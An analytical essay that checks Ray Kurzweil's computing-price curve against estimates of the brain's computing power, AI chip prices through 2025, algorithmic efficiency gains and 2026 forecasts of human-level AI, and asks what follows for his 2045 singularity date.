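Kurzweil's curve and constant yearly doubling give almost the same date for when $1,000 will buy the computing power of one human brain, but their dates for all human brains are six years apart. The shrinking doubling time in Kurzweil's curve has a larger effect than these comparisons suggest, because the curve starts out slower than yearly doubling, with a doubling time of 14.5 months in 2000. If the doubling time had stayed at 14.5 months, $1,000 would buy the computing power of one brain in 2026 and of all brains in 2066.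 The shrinking therefore brings the first date forward by less than four years and the second by about eighteen.

The later date moves forward by more because each doubling on the curve is a little shorter than the one before. The 21.9 doublings up to one brain take 12.5 months on average. The next 33.2 average 9.3 months, and by 2049 the doubling time is down to eight months. We can't tell from records of computing costs up to 2000 whether to expect this, since several curves that predict very different futures fit those records almost equally well.

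Kurzweil no longer clearly expects the doubling period to shrink, since the trend on his 2024 chart is roughly straight. At his current figure of sixteen months per doubling, computing reaches 10^26 in 2074 from his old starting level, 25 years after his published date.

The gap keeps growing after that. In a fictional conversation in Kurzweil's 2005 book, a character from 2004 says that $1,000 of computing in 2080 will do in ten microseconds what ten billion brains would do in ten thousand years, which is about 3 × 10^42 calculations per second. Kurzweil's curve reaches that level before 2080, but if computing power doubled every year from 2000, it would still be a billion times too low in 2080.

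### How much computing does a brain do?

The formula also requires a target level of computing power, which nobody has measured. Kurzweil got 10^16 by rounding up several lower estimates, each extrapolated to the whole brain from the computing power needed to imitate a part that programmers can reproduce.

The best-known estimate of the brain's computing power is Moravec's. The retina detects edges and movement about ten million times a second. Moravec knew from building robot vision systems that each detection takes about a hundred computer instructions, so imitating the retina takes a billion instructions per second. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) multiplied this by 100,000, because the brain is about that much larger than the retina, and got 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain. He recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he had earlier counted the brain's switching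 operations and arrived at 10^12. Computers used for AI at the time ran at a millionth of that speed, and people thought the estimate was horribly pessimistic.

Kurzweil adds two examples in the 2005 book. Software that locates sounds as well as people do needs about 10^11 calculations per second. The regions it imitates contain at least a thousandth of the brain's neurons, which again suggests 10^14 for the whole brain. A simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, a region that helps control movement, needed 10^8 calculations per second, which scales up to 10^15. He chose 10^16 to be on the safe side. He gives 10^19 for copying a particular person's mind, because the simulation might have to include what happens inside each neuron. That figure allows for 10^16 signals per second between neurons and a thousand calculations for each signal.

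Estimating the whole brain's computing power from one region is risky. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for the funder Open Philanthropy. His *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020) points out that the retina does much more than detect edges and movement, since it can also anticipate motion and adapt to different lighting. The brain is also a thousand to a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, connections or energy use. Multiplying Moravec's figure for the retina by those factors gives 10^12 to 10^15 for the brain. Newer models of the retina, which use neural networks, give 10^16 to 10^20.

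Carlsmith puts more weight on a count of signals. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 connections, and he thinks a typical neuron fires only 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross connections each second. If each signal takes 1 to 100 operations, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. In his 2001 estimate, Kurzweil assumed 200 calculations per second at every connection, at least 200 times Carlsmith's firing rate. The two estimates still overlap because Carlsmith allows for more connections and more work per signal.

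Carlsmith (2020) concludes in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* that 10^15 operations per second is more likely than not enough to do what a brain does, given the right software. He puts the chance that it takes more than 10^21 at under 10%. Both are estimates of how much computing is enough, and he compares the problem to estimating the bricks needed for a bridge by looking at an existing one. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, that many will do, but a better design might need far fewer. If the old bridge is made of steel, there may be no single number of bricks that is "equivalent" to it.

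Published estimates disagree even more widely. AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* (2015) gives a range from 10^13.5 to 10^25.

### Do errors in the target matter?

The table tests Kurzweil's claim that they hardly do, with the same starting level as before, 10^9.4 in 2000.

| Target for one brain | Source | Kurzweil's curve | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Carlsmith, low end | 2013 | 2012 | 2018 | 2024 |
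| 10^14 | Moravec | 2017 | 2015 | 2023 | 2031 |
| 10^15 | Carlsmith, probably enough | 2020 | 2019 | 2028 | 2037 |
| 10^16 | Kurzweil | 2023 | 2022 | 2033 | 2044 |
| 10^17 | Carlsmith, high end | 2026 | 2025 | 2038 | 2050 |
| 10^19 | Kurzweil, detailed simulation | 2031 | 2032 | 2048 | 2064 |
| 10^21 | Carlsmith, under 10% chance of needing more | 2037 | 2039 | 2058 | 2077 |

A tenfold error moves the date by 3.3 years if computing power doubles every year, 5 years if it doubles every eighteen months, and 6.6 years if it doubles every two years. On Kurzweil's curve, computing power takes less than 13 years to rise from the bottom of Carlsmith's range, 10^13, to the top, 10^17, so Kurzweil's claim is fair if his doubling times are right. At two years per doubling, the same rise takes 27 years. Because the claim depends on his doubling times, Kurzweil can't use it to defend his dates against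 someone who doubts those times.

AI Impacts applied the same formula to a range for the brain and a range for the hardware on sale. It found that computers would match the brain's performance per dollar anywhere from 14 years before the estimate to 41 years after it. Both ends of that range assume that performance per dollar grows by 16% a year, doubling every 4.7 years. At 78% a year, the fastest growth that AI Impacts considered, the same uncertainty about brains and hardware would span only 14 years instead of 55.

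Still, for a forecaster in 2000, an error in the doubling time could move the date more than an error in the computing target. Doubling every two years instead of every year delayed the date for one brain by 22 years. To cause the same delay at yearly doubling, the target would have to be about 4 million times higher, which would put it well above even the 10^21 that Carlsmith thinks is probably sufficient.

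These estimates all assume that the computer has enough memory and can access it fast enough. Carlsmith states this assumption explicitly and warns that memory is often the real bottleneck. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store all the connection strengths in a simulated brain, so his program had to regenerate the anatomy at every time step. If memory bandwidth limits a simulation, the T in the formula should be the doubling time for bandwidth per dollar, which is about nine years for Nvidia's data-centre chips. A tenfold shortfall would then take about 30 years to make up.

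### What $1,000 bought in 2023 and 2025

Kurzweil's date for when $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain can now be compared with real prices. According to Epoch AI, the average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second. At that rate, $1,000 bought about 9 × 10^13 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. On Kurzweil's curve, it would have bought about 10^17, roughly a thousand times as many.

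The table repeats the conversion for other hardware. Epoch AI supplied the prices and speeds for the AI chips but did not make the comparison with Kurzweil's curve.

| Hardware | Operations per second for $1,000 | Shortfall from 10^16 | Year the curve reaches this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average AI chip, early 2023, 16-bit | 3.5 × 10^13 | 290-fold | 2015 |
| AMD RX 7600 graphics card, 2023, 32-bit | 7.9 × 10^13 | 130-fold | 2016 |
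| Average AI chip, late 2025, 16-bit | 8.8 × 10^13 | 110-fold | 2016 |
| Google TPU v6e, 16-bit | 2.3 × 10^14 | 44-fold | 2018 |
| Average AI chip, late 2025, 4-bit | 3.5 × 10^14 | 29-fold | 2018 |

None of the hardware reaches 10^16. The average AI chip was eight years behind the curve in early 2023 and more than nine at the end of 2025.

Some of these figures are too high. The 4-bit row treats every chip as able to use 4-bit numbers, but older ones can't. For Nvidia's GB300, which made up about half of the spending in late 2025, dividing by 16 overstates the real 16-bit speed by half. A buyer with $1,000 would also have to spend some of it on the rest of the computer. On the other hand, Nvidia's large profit raises the average prices, which may be one reason a cheap graphics card from 2023 does about as well in the table as the average AI chip two and a half years later.

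The 2023 point on the updated chart in *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* is a graphics card that sold for $269.99 and performed 21.4 trillion operations per second. Because the chart covers about twenty orders of magnitude, a point two orders of magnitude too low can look close to the line, even though the gap is 6.6 doublings, or ten years at eighteen months each.

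The card supports the eighteen-month figure well. Starting from Kurzweil's level for 2000, doubling every eighteen months gives 1.0 × 10^14 for 2023, about 30% more than the card delivers. Doubling every year gives 2.1 × 10^16, about 270 times what the card delivers. The average AI chip of late 2025 implies a doubling every 21 months since 2000, or every 18 months if we count 4-bit operations. Kurzweil's own figure for a Google computer in 2023, 130 billion calculations per second per dollar, also falls short of one brain for $1,000, by a factor of about 80.

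### The factor of 100

Kurzweil could defend his forecast by pointing out that he expected neural-network calculations to be at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones. If conventional computing therefore belongs a hundred times below his curve, $1,000 should have bought about 10^14 conventional calculations per second in 2023. The graphics card comes close to that, so on this reading the forecast was nearly right.

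But most of the hardware in the table already does neural-network calculations. To work out the effect of a connection, a chip multiplies a signal by the connection's strength and adds the result to a total. Tensor cores do this, and the peak speeds that Epoch AI uses depend on them. The table therefore already gives AI chips' prices for neural-network calculations, so we can't assume the chips are 100 times cheaper than it shows. If anything, the table makes them look cheaper than they are, because makers count the multiplication and the addition as two operations, although together they handle only one connection.

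The allowance would apply only if someone sold hardware that handles connections 100 times more cheaply than an AI chip. Kurzweil had analog circuits in mind. He explained in 2005 that one transistor can multiply two values represented as voltages, while a digital circuit needs thousands of transistors for the same job. He also acknowledged that analog circuits take so long to design that most researchers prefer to simulate the brain in software.

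Even with the full hundredfold allowance, computing would be falling behind the curve. A hundredth of the curve's value at the end of 2025 was 10^15, and the average AI chip delivered about an eleventh of that at 16-bit precision.

The 2005 book makes similar allowances. In its chart, $1,000 buys one brain's worth of computing in 2025, two years later than in the book's own appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*. Kurzweil then brings the date forward to 2020 with two shortcuts. Chips designed for repetitive calculations could be a thousand times better value than general-purpose processors, and software could borrow idle computers over the internet for another factor of 100 or more. Graphics and AI chips are already specialised in this way, so the table includes the first gain. Borrowing idle machines might make computing cheaper for a few people, but it doesn't lower the price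 of a new chip.

### New dates from the end of 2025

AI chips average 8.8 × 10^13 operations per second for $1,000 at 16 bits. That number must double 6.8 times to reach Kurzweil's figure for one brain and 40.1 times to reach his figure for all brains. The formula then gives these dates, which assume a constant doubling time and are not anyone's published forecast.

| Doubling time from the end of 2025 | One brain (10^16) | All human brains (10^26) |
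|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2033 | 2066 |
| 16 months, Kurzweil's figure in 2024 | 2035 | 2079 |
| 1.5 years | 2036 | 2086 |
| 1.7 years, Epoch AI's estimate | 2038 | 2094 |
| 2.3 years, slow end of Epoch AI's range | 2042 | 2118 |

If computing instead returned immediately to the growth rates on Kurzweil's curve, without making up the shortfall, the dates would be 2032 and 2055. Although computing is now a thousand times below the curve, the later date would slip by only six years, because the curve's doubling times become so short. A sceptic who accepts both the prices and Kurzweil's acceleration therefore has little reason to move the later date far.

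Starting from 4-bit operations requires two fewer doublings, which makes each date in the table two to five years earlier. But if the chip shortage of 2026 holds prices still for two years and growth then resumes at its old rate, every date becomes two years later.

For one brain, the choice of target now affects the date more than the doubling time does. With fewer than seven doublings to go, the dates in the table are only nine years apart. At Epoch AI's pace, $1,000 buys Carlsmith's 10^15 in 2032, his upper figure of 10^17 in 2043 and Kurzweil's 10^19 for a detailed simulation in 2055. It already buys more than Carlsmith's lower figure of 10^13. Kurzweil was roughly right to dismiss errors in the target when the date was decades away, but that argument weakens as the date approaches.

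At the end of 2025, hardware that met Moravec's target of 10^14 instructions per second cost about $1,140. His 1998 forecast that cheap machines would reach brain-level power in the 2020s therefore looks good by his own standard, although the hardware is measured in 16-bit operations, which are not quite equivalent to his instructions.

For the computing power of all human brains combined, the predicted date still depends far more on the doubling time than on the estimate of the brain's computing power. Forty doublings remain, so the dates in the table differ by 52 years, while a tenfold error in the brain estimate moves the date by less than six years at Epoch AI's pace.

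### What happens to 2045?

Kurzweil predicted that the machine intelligence added in 2045 would equal a billion times all human intelligence. This requires $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations per second by then. To reach that level, the amount of computing $1,000 buys would have to double every 9.8 months on average starting from his figure for 2000, or every 5.7 months starting from the level at the end of 2025.

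Kurzweil's earlier milestone, the year when a trillion dollars buys the capacity of all human brains, also moves later than the early 2030s. The table shows the new date, calculated from the 2025 starting level, and how much capacity a trillion dollars would buy in 2045.

| Doubling time from the end of 2025 | $1 trillion buys the capacity of all human brains | What $1 trillion buys in 2045 |
|---|---|---|
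| 1 year | 2036 | 460 times all human brains |
| 16 months | 2040 | 17 times |
| 1.5 years | 2041 | 6 times |
| 1.7 years | 2043 | 2 times |
| 2.3 years | 2049 | a quarter |

At Epoch AI's doubling rate, the milestone arrives only two years before 2045, Kurzweil's date for the singularity. Even with yearly doubling, the total for 2045 would be about two million times smaller than the billion he predicted.

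Higher spending can't close a gap of that size. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to about $196 billion spent on AI chips in 2025, so a trillion dollars a year is plausible and several trillion might be. Reaching the billionfold level in 2045 with yearly doubling would take about two million trillion dollars, thousands of times the output of the world economy. Kurzweil's 2005 book puts spending at more than $100 billion a year in one chapter and already at about a trillion in the appendix, but this tenfold difference hardly matters here.

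The 2045 date could still hold with yearly doubling if the singularity required much less computing power, such as a few hundred times human capacity. If doubling takes two years or more, the computing power added each year would not match even humanity's total capacity until after 2045.

The newer definition in Kurzweil's 2024 book, under which people expand their own minds millions of times, requires less computing power. A million times his figure for one brain is 10^22 calculations per second. If computing power per dollar doubles every sixteen months from the end of 2025, hardware that fast would cost about $6 million in 2045 and would not fall to $1,000 until 2062. At Epoch AI's pace, it would cost about $49 million in 2045. People could take turns using shared machines, but each would then have the larger mind only part of the time.

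## Does a singularity follow from cheaper computing?

Not by itself, and Kurzweil has never claimed that it does. In *The Singularity Is Near* he calls hardware necessary but not sufficient. To get from cheaper chips to a singularity, he needs five premises:

1. The amount of computing a dollar buys keeps doubling.
2. It reaches the level of a human brain.
3. The software to make use of that hardware arrives in time.
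4. Machines then improve themselves, or design better machines.
5. Change becomes too fast for people to follow.

If each premise had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, all five together would have a 33% chance. A singularity could still come without such cheap chips if better software or higher spending made up for the lack of them. Whether computing power doubles every year or every eighteen months directly affects only the first two premises.

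### Does every exponential flatten out?

The physicist Theodore Modis compiled some of the historical milestones that Kurzweil used as evidence of acceleration, but drew the opposite conclusion from them. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), he argued that exponential growth in nature always turns out to be the early part of an S-curve. The simplest S-curve follows

dy/dt = ry(1 − y/M),

where M is the ceiling. When y is at 1% of the ceiling, it still grows at 99% of its original rate, and records of computing costs are far too noisy to reveal the difference. If the doubling time starts at eighteen months, y needs only ten more years to reach half the ceiling, and by then its growth rate has halved. A long record of steady growth therefore gives little warning of a slowdown.

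Kurzweil replies that a new paradigm takes over when the old one levels off. Modis can answer that the whole chain of paradigms may follow a larger S-curve. We can't settle this from the record, because nobody knows where the ceiling is. But the objection is much stronger against some of Kurzweil's dates than others. Matching one brain for $1,000 takes fewer than seven more doublings, but matching all human brains takes forty, a trillionfold improvement, so growth is far more likely to hit a ceiling first.

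### Will the software arrive in time?

Rich buyers have had brain-level hardware for years. Japan's K computer passed 10^16 calculations per second, Kurzweil's figure for one brain, in 2011, but it did not become intelligent. According to Epoch AI, the largest known AI data centre has the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, which at 16-bit precision is enough for about 150,000 brains on the same figure. We can therefore use the date when $1,000 buys a brain's worth of computing to estimate when such hardware will become common, but not when anyone will know how to program it.

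Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves made this objection in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). Kurzweil expects the software to come from studying the brain, but they thought this would become harder as it went on, an effect they called the "complexity brake". The more closely scientists look at the brain, the more variation they find, and the more specialised knowledge they need to explain it. In the equation dW/dt = cW^a for the growth of knowledge, this means a is below 1, the case Kurzweil's appendix leaves out.

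Kurzweil answered in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity* (2011) that the genome limits how complicated the brain's design can be. By his estimate, the human genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, about half of which concern the brain. The brain has at least a hundred trillion connections, so the genome can't specify each one. Much of the structure has to come from repeated patterns and from learning.

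This argument is a good reply to the claim that scientists must work out every circuit separately, but it is a weaker reason to expect quick progress, because a short description can be very hard to understand. The rules of chess fit on a page, but working out how to play well took centuries. A genome also needs a living cell and years of experience to produce a brain.

AI developers mostly ended up training large neural networks on text and other data, without first working out how each region of the brain does its job. Allen and Greaves had a strong case against Kurzweil's plan to get the software by studying the brain, but there turned out to be another way to get it.

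Kurzweil's reply also made a better argument, which did not depend on brain science. He cited a test problem in production planning that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. Processor speed therefore doubled every eighteen months, while the gain from algorithms doubled in a little under a year. One problem proves little about software in general, but AI has since shown a similar pattern.

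### Does a faster computer understand anything?

In his 1999 review of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* for the New York Review of Books, the philosopher John Searle accepted all of Kurzweil's forecasts about computers' hardware and abilities, but argued that these had nothing to do with whether computers would understand or be conscious. He imagined a man who doesn't know chess, locked in a room with a rule book. People pass him symbols that represent positions on a board, and he looks up which symbols to pass back. With a good enough rule book he wins, though he has no idea that he is playing chess. Searle thought that Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion, understood no more than this man.

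He also pointed out that a perfect computer simulation of a stomach can't digest a pizza, and he saw no more reason to expect a simulation of a brain to be conscious. He wrote that more computing power "moves us not one bit closer to creating a conscious machine".

Kurzweil tries to answer the objection with brain implants. Cochlear implants already replace part of the auditory system, so surgeons could in principle replace the brain piece by piece, and it is hard to say at which piece consciousness would disappear. Searle replied that this abandons Kurzweil's main thesis. A device that has the same physical effects as the tissue it replaces might well preserve consciousness, but it would do so because of those effects and not because of the computation.

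Many philosophers reject Searle's argument, and some say that the whole room understands chess even if the man doesn't. But Kurzweil's forecast of accelerating technology doesn't depend on who is right, because a machine could design better chips without understanding them. Searle's objection matters more for Kurzweil's newer definition of the singularity, in which people expand their own minds. If the added computing isn't conscious, people may gain a very good tool without expanding their minds.

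### Why AI computing has grown faster than chips improve

The computing that a developer uses equals the money it spends multiplied by the computing each dollar buys. The two growth factors therefore multiply. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training a leading model rises 3.5-fold a year and that AI chips give 1.49 times as much performance per dollar each year. Together these make

3.5 × 1.49 = 5.2,

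which is close to the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI finds in training compute. The periods differ, since the figure for chips starts in 2023 and the one for training compute in 2020, so the match is partly luck. On these numbers, spending provides about three quarters of the doublings and cheaper chips the other quarter.

*Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) makes a similar estimate for all the AI chips in the world, and *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) does so for newly sold chips. The table also includes Epoch AI's estimates for two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic.

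| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar of AI chips | 1.49-fold | 21 months |
| Computing power of chips sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| OpenAI's spending on computing | 3-fold | 8 months |
| Total AI computing available, since 2022 | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| Cost of training a leading model | 3.5-fold | 7 months |
| Anthropic's spending on computing | 4-fold | 6 months |
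| Computing used to train a leading language model | 5-fold | 5 months |

If newly sold computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much every year, total spending on chips must be growing about 1.7-fold a year. The cost of a leading training run has grown twice as fast, which is possible only while developers put a growing share of the world's chips into their largest runs.

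Total spending can't keep growing at these rates either. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If its spending quadrupled every year for four more years, it would reach about $10 trillion a year, around a third of current US economic output. Growth across the industry has already slowed. The computing power of newly sold chips grew about sixfold in 2023, but 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI also sees signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

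Once spending on computing can grow no faster than the economy, the supply of computing will grow at little more than the rate at which chips get cheaper. The difference between a doubling time of one year and one of eighteen months will then matter a great deal for AI. It has mattered much less during the 2020s because rising spending has had a far larger effect on supply.

### Getting more from the same computing

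Developers also find ways to reach the same level of AI performance with less computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that this algorithmic efficiency increases about sixfold a year, which means it doubles in under five months. At that rate, if training a model takes 10^26 operations one year, training an equally capable model would take about 1.7 × 10^25 the next.

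Efficiency multiplies with the other two factors, so we can compare how much each contributes.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of the doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | 6-fold | 52% |
| Higher spending on training | 3.5-fold | 36% |
| Cheaper computing | 1.49-fold | 12% |
| All three | 31-fold | 100% |

Cheaper computing is the smallest of the three, and the only one that Kurzweil's curve measures. If computing per dollar doubled every eighteen months, the three together would produce 33-fold growth a year, and if it doubled every year, they would produce 42-fold growth. Either rate is much faster than anything Kurzweil's curve shows for these years.

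The sixfold figure is the least certain number in the table. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a similarly low estimate for improvements in the core learning algorithm. It finds that, apart from the Transformer, the network design that nearly all language models use, these improvements have probably raised training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, which is about 30% a year.

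Both estimates leave things out. Patel and Han used at most 10^19 operations per model, a ten-millionth of what a leading developer might use, so they could have missed techniques that help only large models. They also tested only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict its data. But even if efficiency grows only 1.9-fold a year, cheaper chips provide just a sixth of the doublings.

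Anthropic's own data suggest that algorithms matter more than the computing used in training. Kaplan (2026), its chief science officer, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Our World in Data estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, the highest estimate for any model and more than nine times what those Claude models used.

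Kaplan's post gives the example of three Claude models from 2024 and 2025. Their pretraining loss was almost identical, but their scores on Anthropic's capabilities index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. The later gains came largely from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for answers that succeed. That stage also uses computing, so not all of the improvement is algorithmic.

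Kaplan still called computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it to test ideas and to generate training data. This gives chip prices an indirect effect, and we can estimate its size. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

L^0.55 × C^0.45,

where L is research labour and C is the computing available for experiments. Suppose that spending and labour follow the same path in two worlds, but computing per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year in one and doubles every year in the other. After ten years, researchers in the second world have 19 times as much computing, and by this formula their software improves 3.8 times as fast. Cheaper chips can therefore be a small direct cause of AI progress and still have a large effect in the long run.

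There is probably plenty of room for better algorithms. Kurzweil estimates that running a human brain takes 10^16 calculations per second. At that rate, the computing that went into GPT-6 Astra could run one for about 3,000 years, whereas a person learns a profession in a few decades.

### Do the machines improve themselves?

Kurzweil's feedback loop depends on hardware, but researchers in 2026 worry most about a software loop, in which AI models help write the code and test the ideas behind the next models. The software loop can run much faster because it doesn't require building a factory first.

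METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks looking for this effect at Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice its previous pace, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out how uncertain the speed-up is. It ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and is 1.4-fold when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

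Two critics explain the speed-up differently. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing for their experiments. Allowing for that, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. The blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that progress at OpenAI also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to be the cause. The usual explanation for that jump is large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic's jump came about a year later and was about the same size, so it may have come from the same technique, adopted later. This is a serious alternative because it implies a single change of pace, whereas self-improvement implies further acceleration.

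Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The outcome depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to get. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency takes 4.6 months to double now and that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into 46 months. If each doubling instead takes 10% more time than the one before, the tenth takes 11 months and progress keeps slowing. Toby Ord's work on such loops implies that the infinite case can't happen as long as training and testing a model take some minimum time.

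A fixed supply of chips could also slow the loop. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, considers techniques that help only when developers train with a lot of computing. Some past progress in algorithms may therefore have depended on growth in computing. He thinks this weakens the case for a software-only explosion, though probably only slightly, because companies are likely to measure their algorithmic progress every few months, too short a time for computing to grow much.

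### What would cheaper chips do to the whole economy?

Even very fast progress in computing might leave most of life unchanged. The economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2005), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, took Kurzweil's hardware trend seriously and asked what it would do to economic growth. His answer depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, which measures how strongly buyers respond when the price falls. With an elasticity of ε, total spending on computing changes by a factor of

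2^(ε − 1)

each time the price halves. If ε is 0.5, spending falls by 29%. People do much the same things as before at almost no cost, and computing becomes too small a part of the economy to affect its growth. If ε is 1.5, spending rises by 41%, and computing takes over more and more of the economy.

Suppose, for example, that computing improves by 41% a year, a doubling every two years, and everything else improves by 1%. If computing makes up 5% of the economy, total growth is about 3% a year. If it makes up half, growth is 21%. Growth can stay at the familiar 3% only if the elasticity is very close to one, so that computing's share hardly changes. That condition is the "knife-edge" in Quiggin's title.

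Quiggin suggested a reason why the elasticity might be close to one. In weather forecasting, each equal gain in accuracy takes many times more computing than the last, and most problems may eventually become like that. A commenter on his post pointed to Amdahl's law, which implies that speeding up only the easy parts of a job doesn't help much.

In 2005 he thought the elasticity was a little above one. Since then, spending on AI chips has grown by about 70% a year, while the price of a given amount of computing has fallen by about a third a year. If lower prices caused all the growth in demand, the elasticity would be 2.3. But demand also rose because better algorithms made each calculation more useful and because investors expected large profits, so the true elasticity is probably smaller. The figures show that computing's share of the economy is rising for now, but we can't infer from them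 or from the doubling time whether it will rise far enough to bring about anything like Kurzweil's singularity.

### What do forecasters expect in late 2026?

In 1999, Kurzweil first predicted human-level AI for 2029. That was unusually early at the time and remained so for more than twenty years. In a 2022 AI Impacts survey, the combined forecast of machine-learning researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at every task by 2059.

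By late 2026 some prominent forecasters expected human-level AI sooner than Kurzweil did. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Digg reported in November that Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. The Free Press Journal reported in October that Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, expected artificial general intelligence within two to three years, a range that ends at about Kurzweil's date. Hassabis uses a demanding standard, a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

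None of the methods that Lifland and colleagues publish starts from the price of computing. They extend trends in the quality of AI models' research judgement, in how much more productive AI makes researchers, and in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated. The simple extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. A more detailed model, restricted to scenarios that match METR's estimate of the current speed-up, gives a median of February 2027.

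Several of these methods depend on data from a single company, and METR's report was the largest reason for the change in forecast. If the sceptics are right about Anthropic's acceleration, much of the case for 2027 fails. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given the present speed-up a chance of less than 4%. Events may have moved unexpectedly fast, or the model may be poor, and the second possibility is a reason to trust its new dates less.

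The reports on Legg and Hassabis give their judgements rather than models that others could check. Both men have seen AI systems that the public hasn't, but they also work for a company that sells AI. Legg's view is also not fully independent of Kurzweil's. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* had helped convince him around 2000 that computing and data would grow exponentially for decades. He concluded that algorithms able to use them would become more and more valuable, and soon began predicting human-level AI for the late 2020s.

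### Can the date be right if the curve was wrong?

Human-level AI could easily arrive around 2029 even though Kurzweil's hardware curve rose far too fast. At the end of 2025, $1,000 bought about a thousandth of the computing power on his curve. But developers of leading models spend far more than $1,000. When the cost of a training run grows 3.5-fold a year, the extra spending makes up for a thousandfold shortfall in five and a half years, and better algorithms add further gains.

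If Kurzweil had correctly assumed that computing power would double every eighteen months from 2000, his hardware date would have been 2033 instead of 2023. He expected human-level AI six years after that, so his date for it would have moved from 2029 to 2039. If human-level AI arrives by 2029, the more accurate hardware forecast would have given him a worse date, because his optimism about the price of computing roughly offset his failure to allow for how much developers would spend.

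Kurzweil's chess forecast deserves more credit for its method than his forecast of human-level AI, because for chess he extrapolated the quantity that mattered. For human-level AI, he extrapolated computing per dollar, which turned out to be the smallest of the three main contributors, and the software did not come from the source he expected.

Kurzweil still deserves credit for his broader prediction that growth in computing would make machine intelligence practical within a few decades, at a time when most experts expected it much later or not at all. He also expected spending on computing to rise. His equation for the effect of that rise fails badly, but the rise has been one of the main reasons for AI's progress in the 2020s.

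Kurzweil deserves none of this credit for his 2045 singularity date. If AI reaches human level before 2030 and then improves its own software at an increasing pace, a singularity could come many years earlier than he expects. If a shortage of chips, slow experiments or parts of the economy that computers can't speed up soon limit that process, 2045 could be far too early. In both cases, the date doesn't depend on when $1,000 buys the computing power of all human brains.
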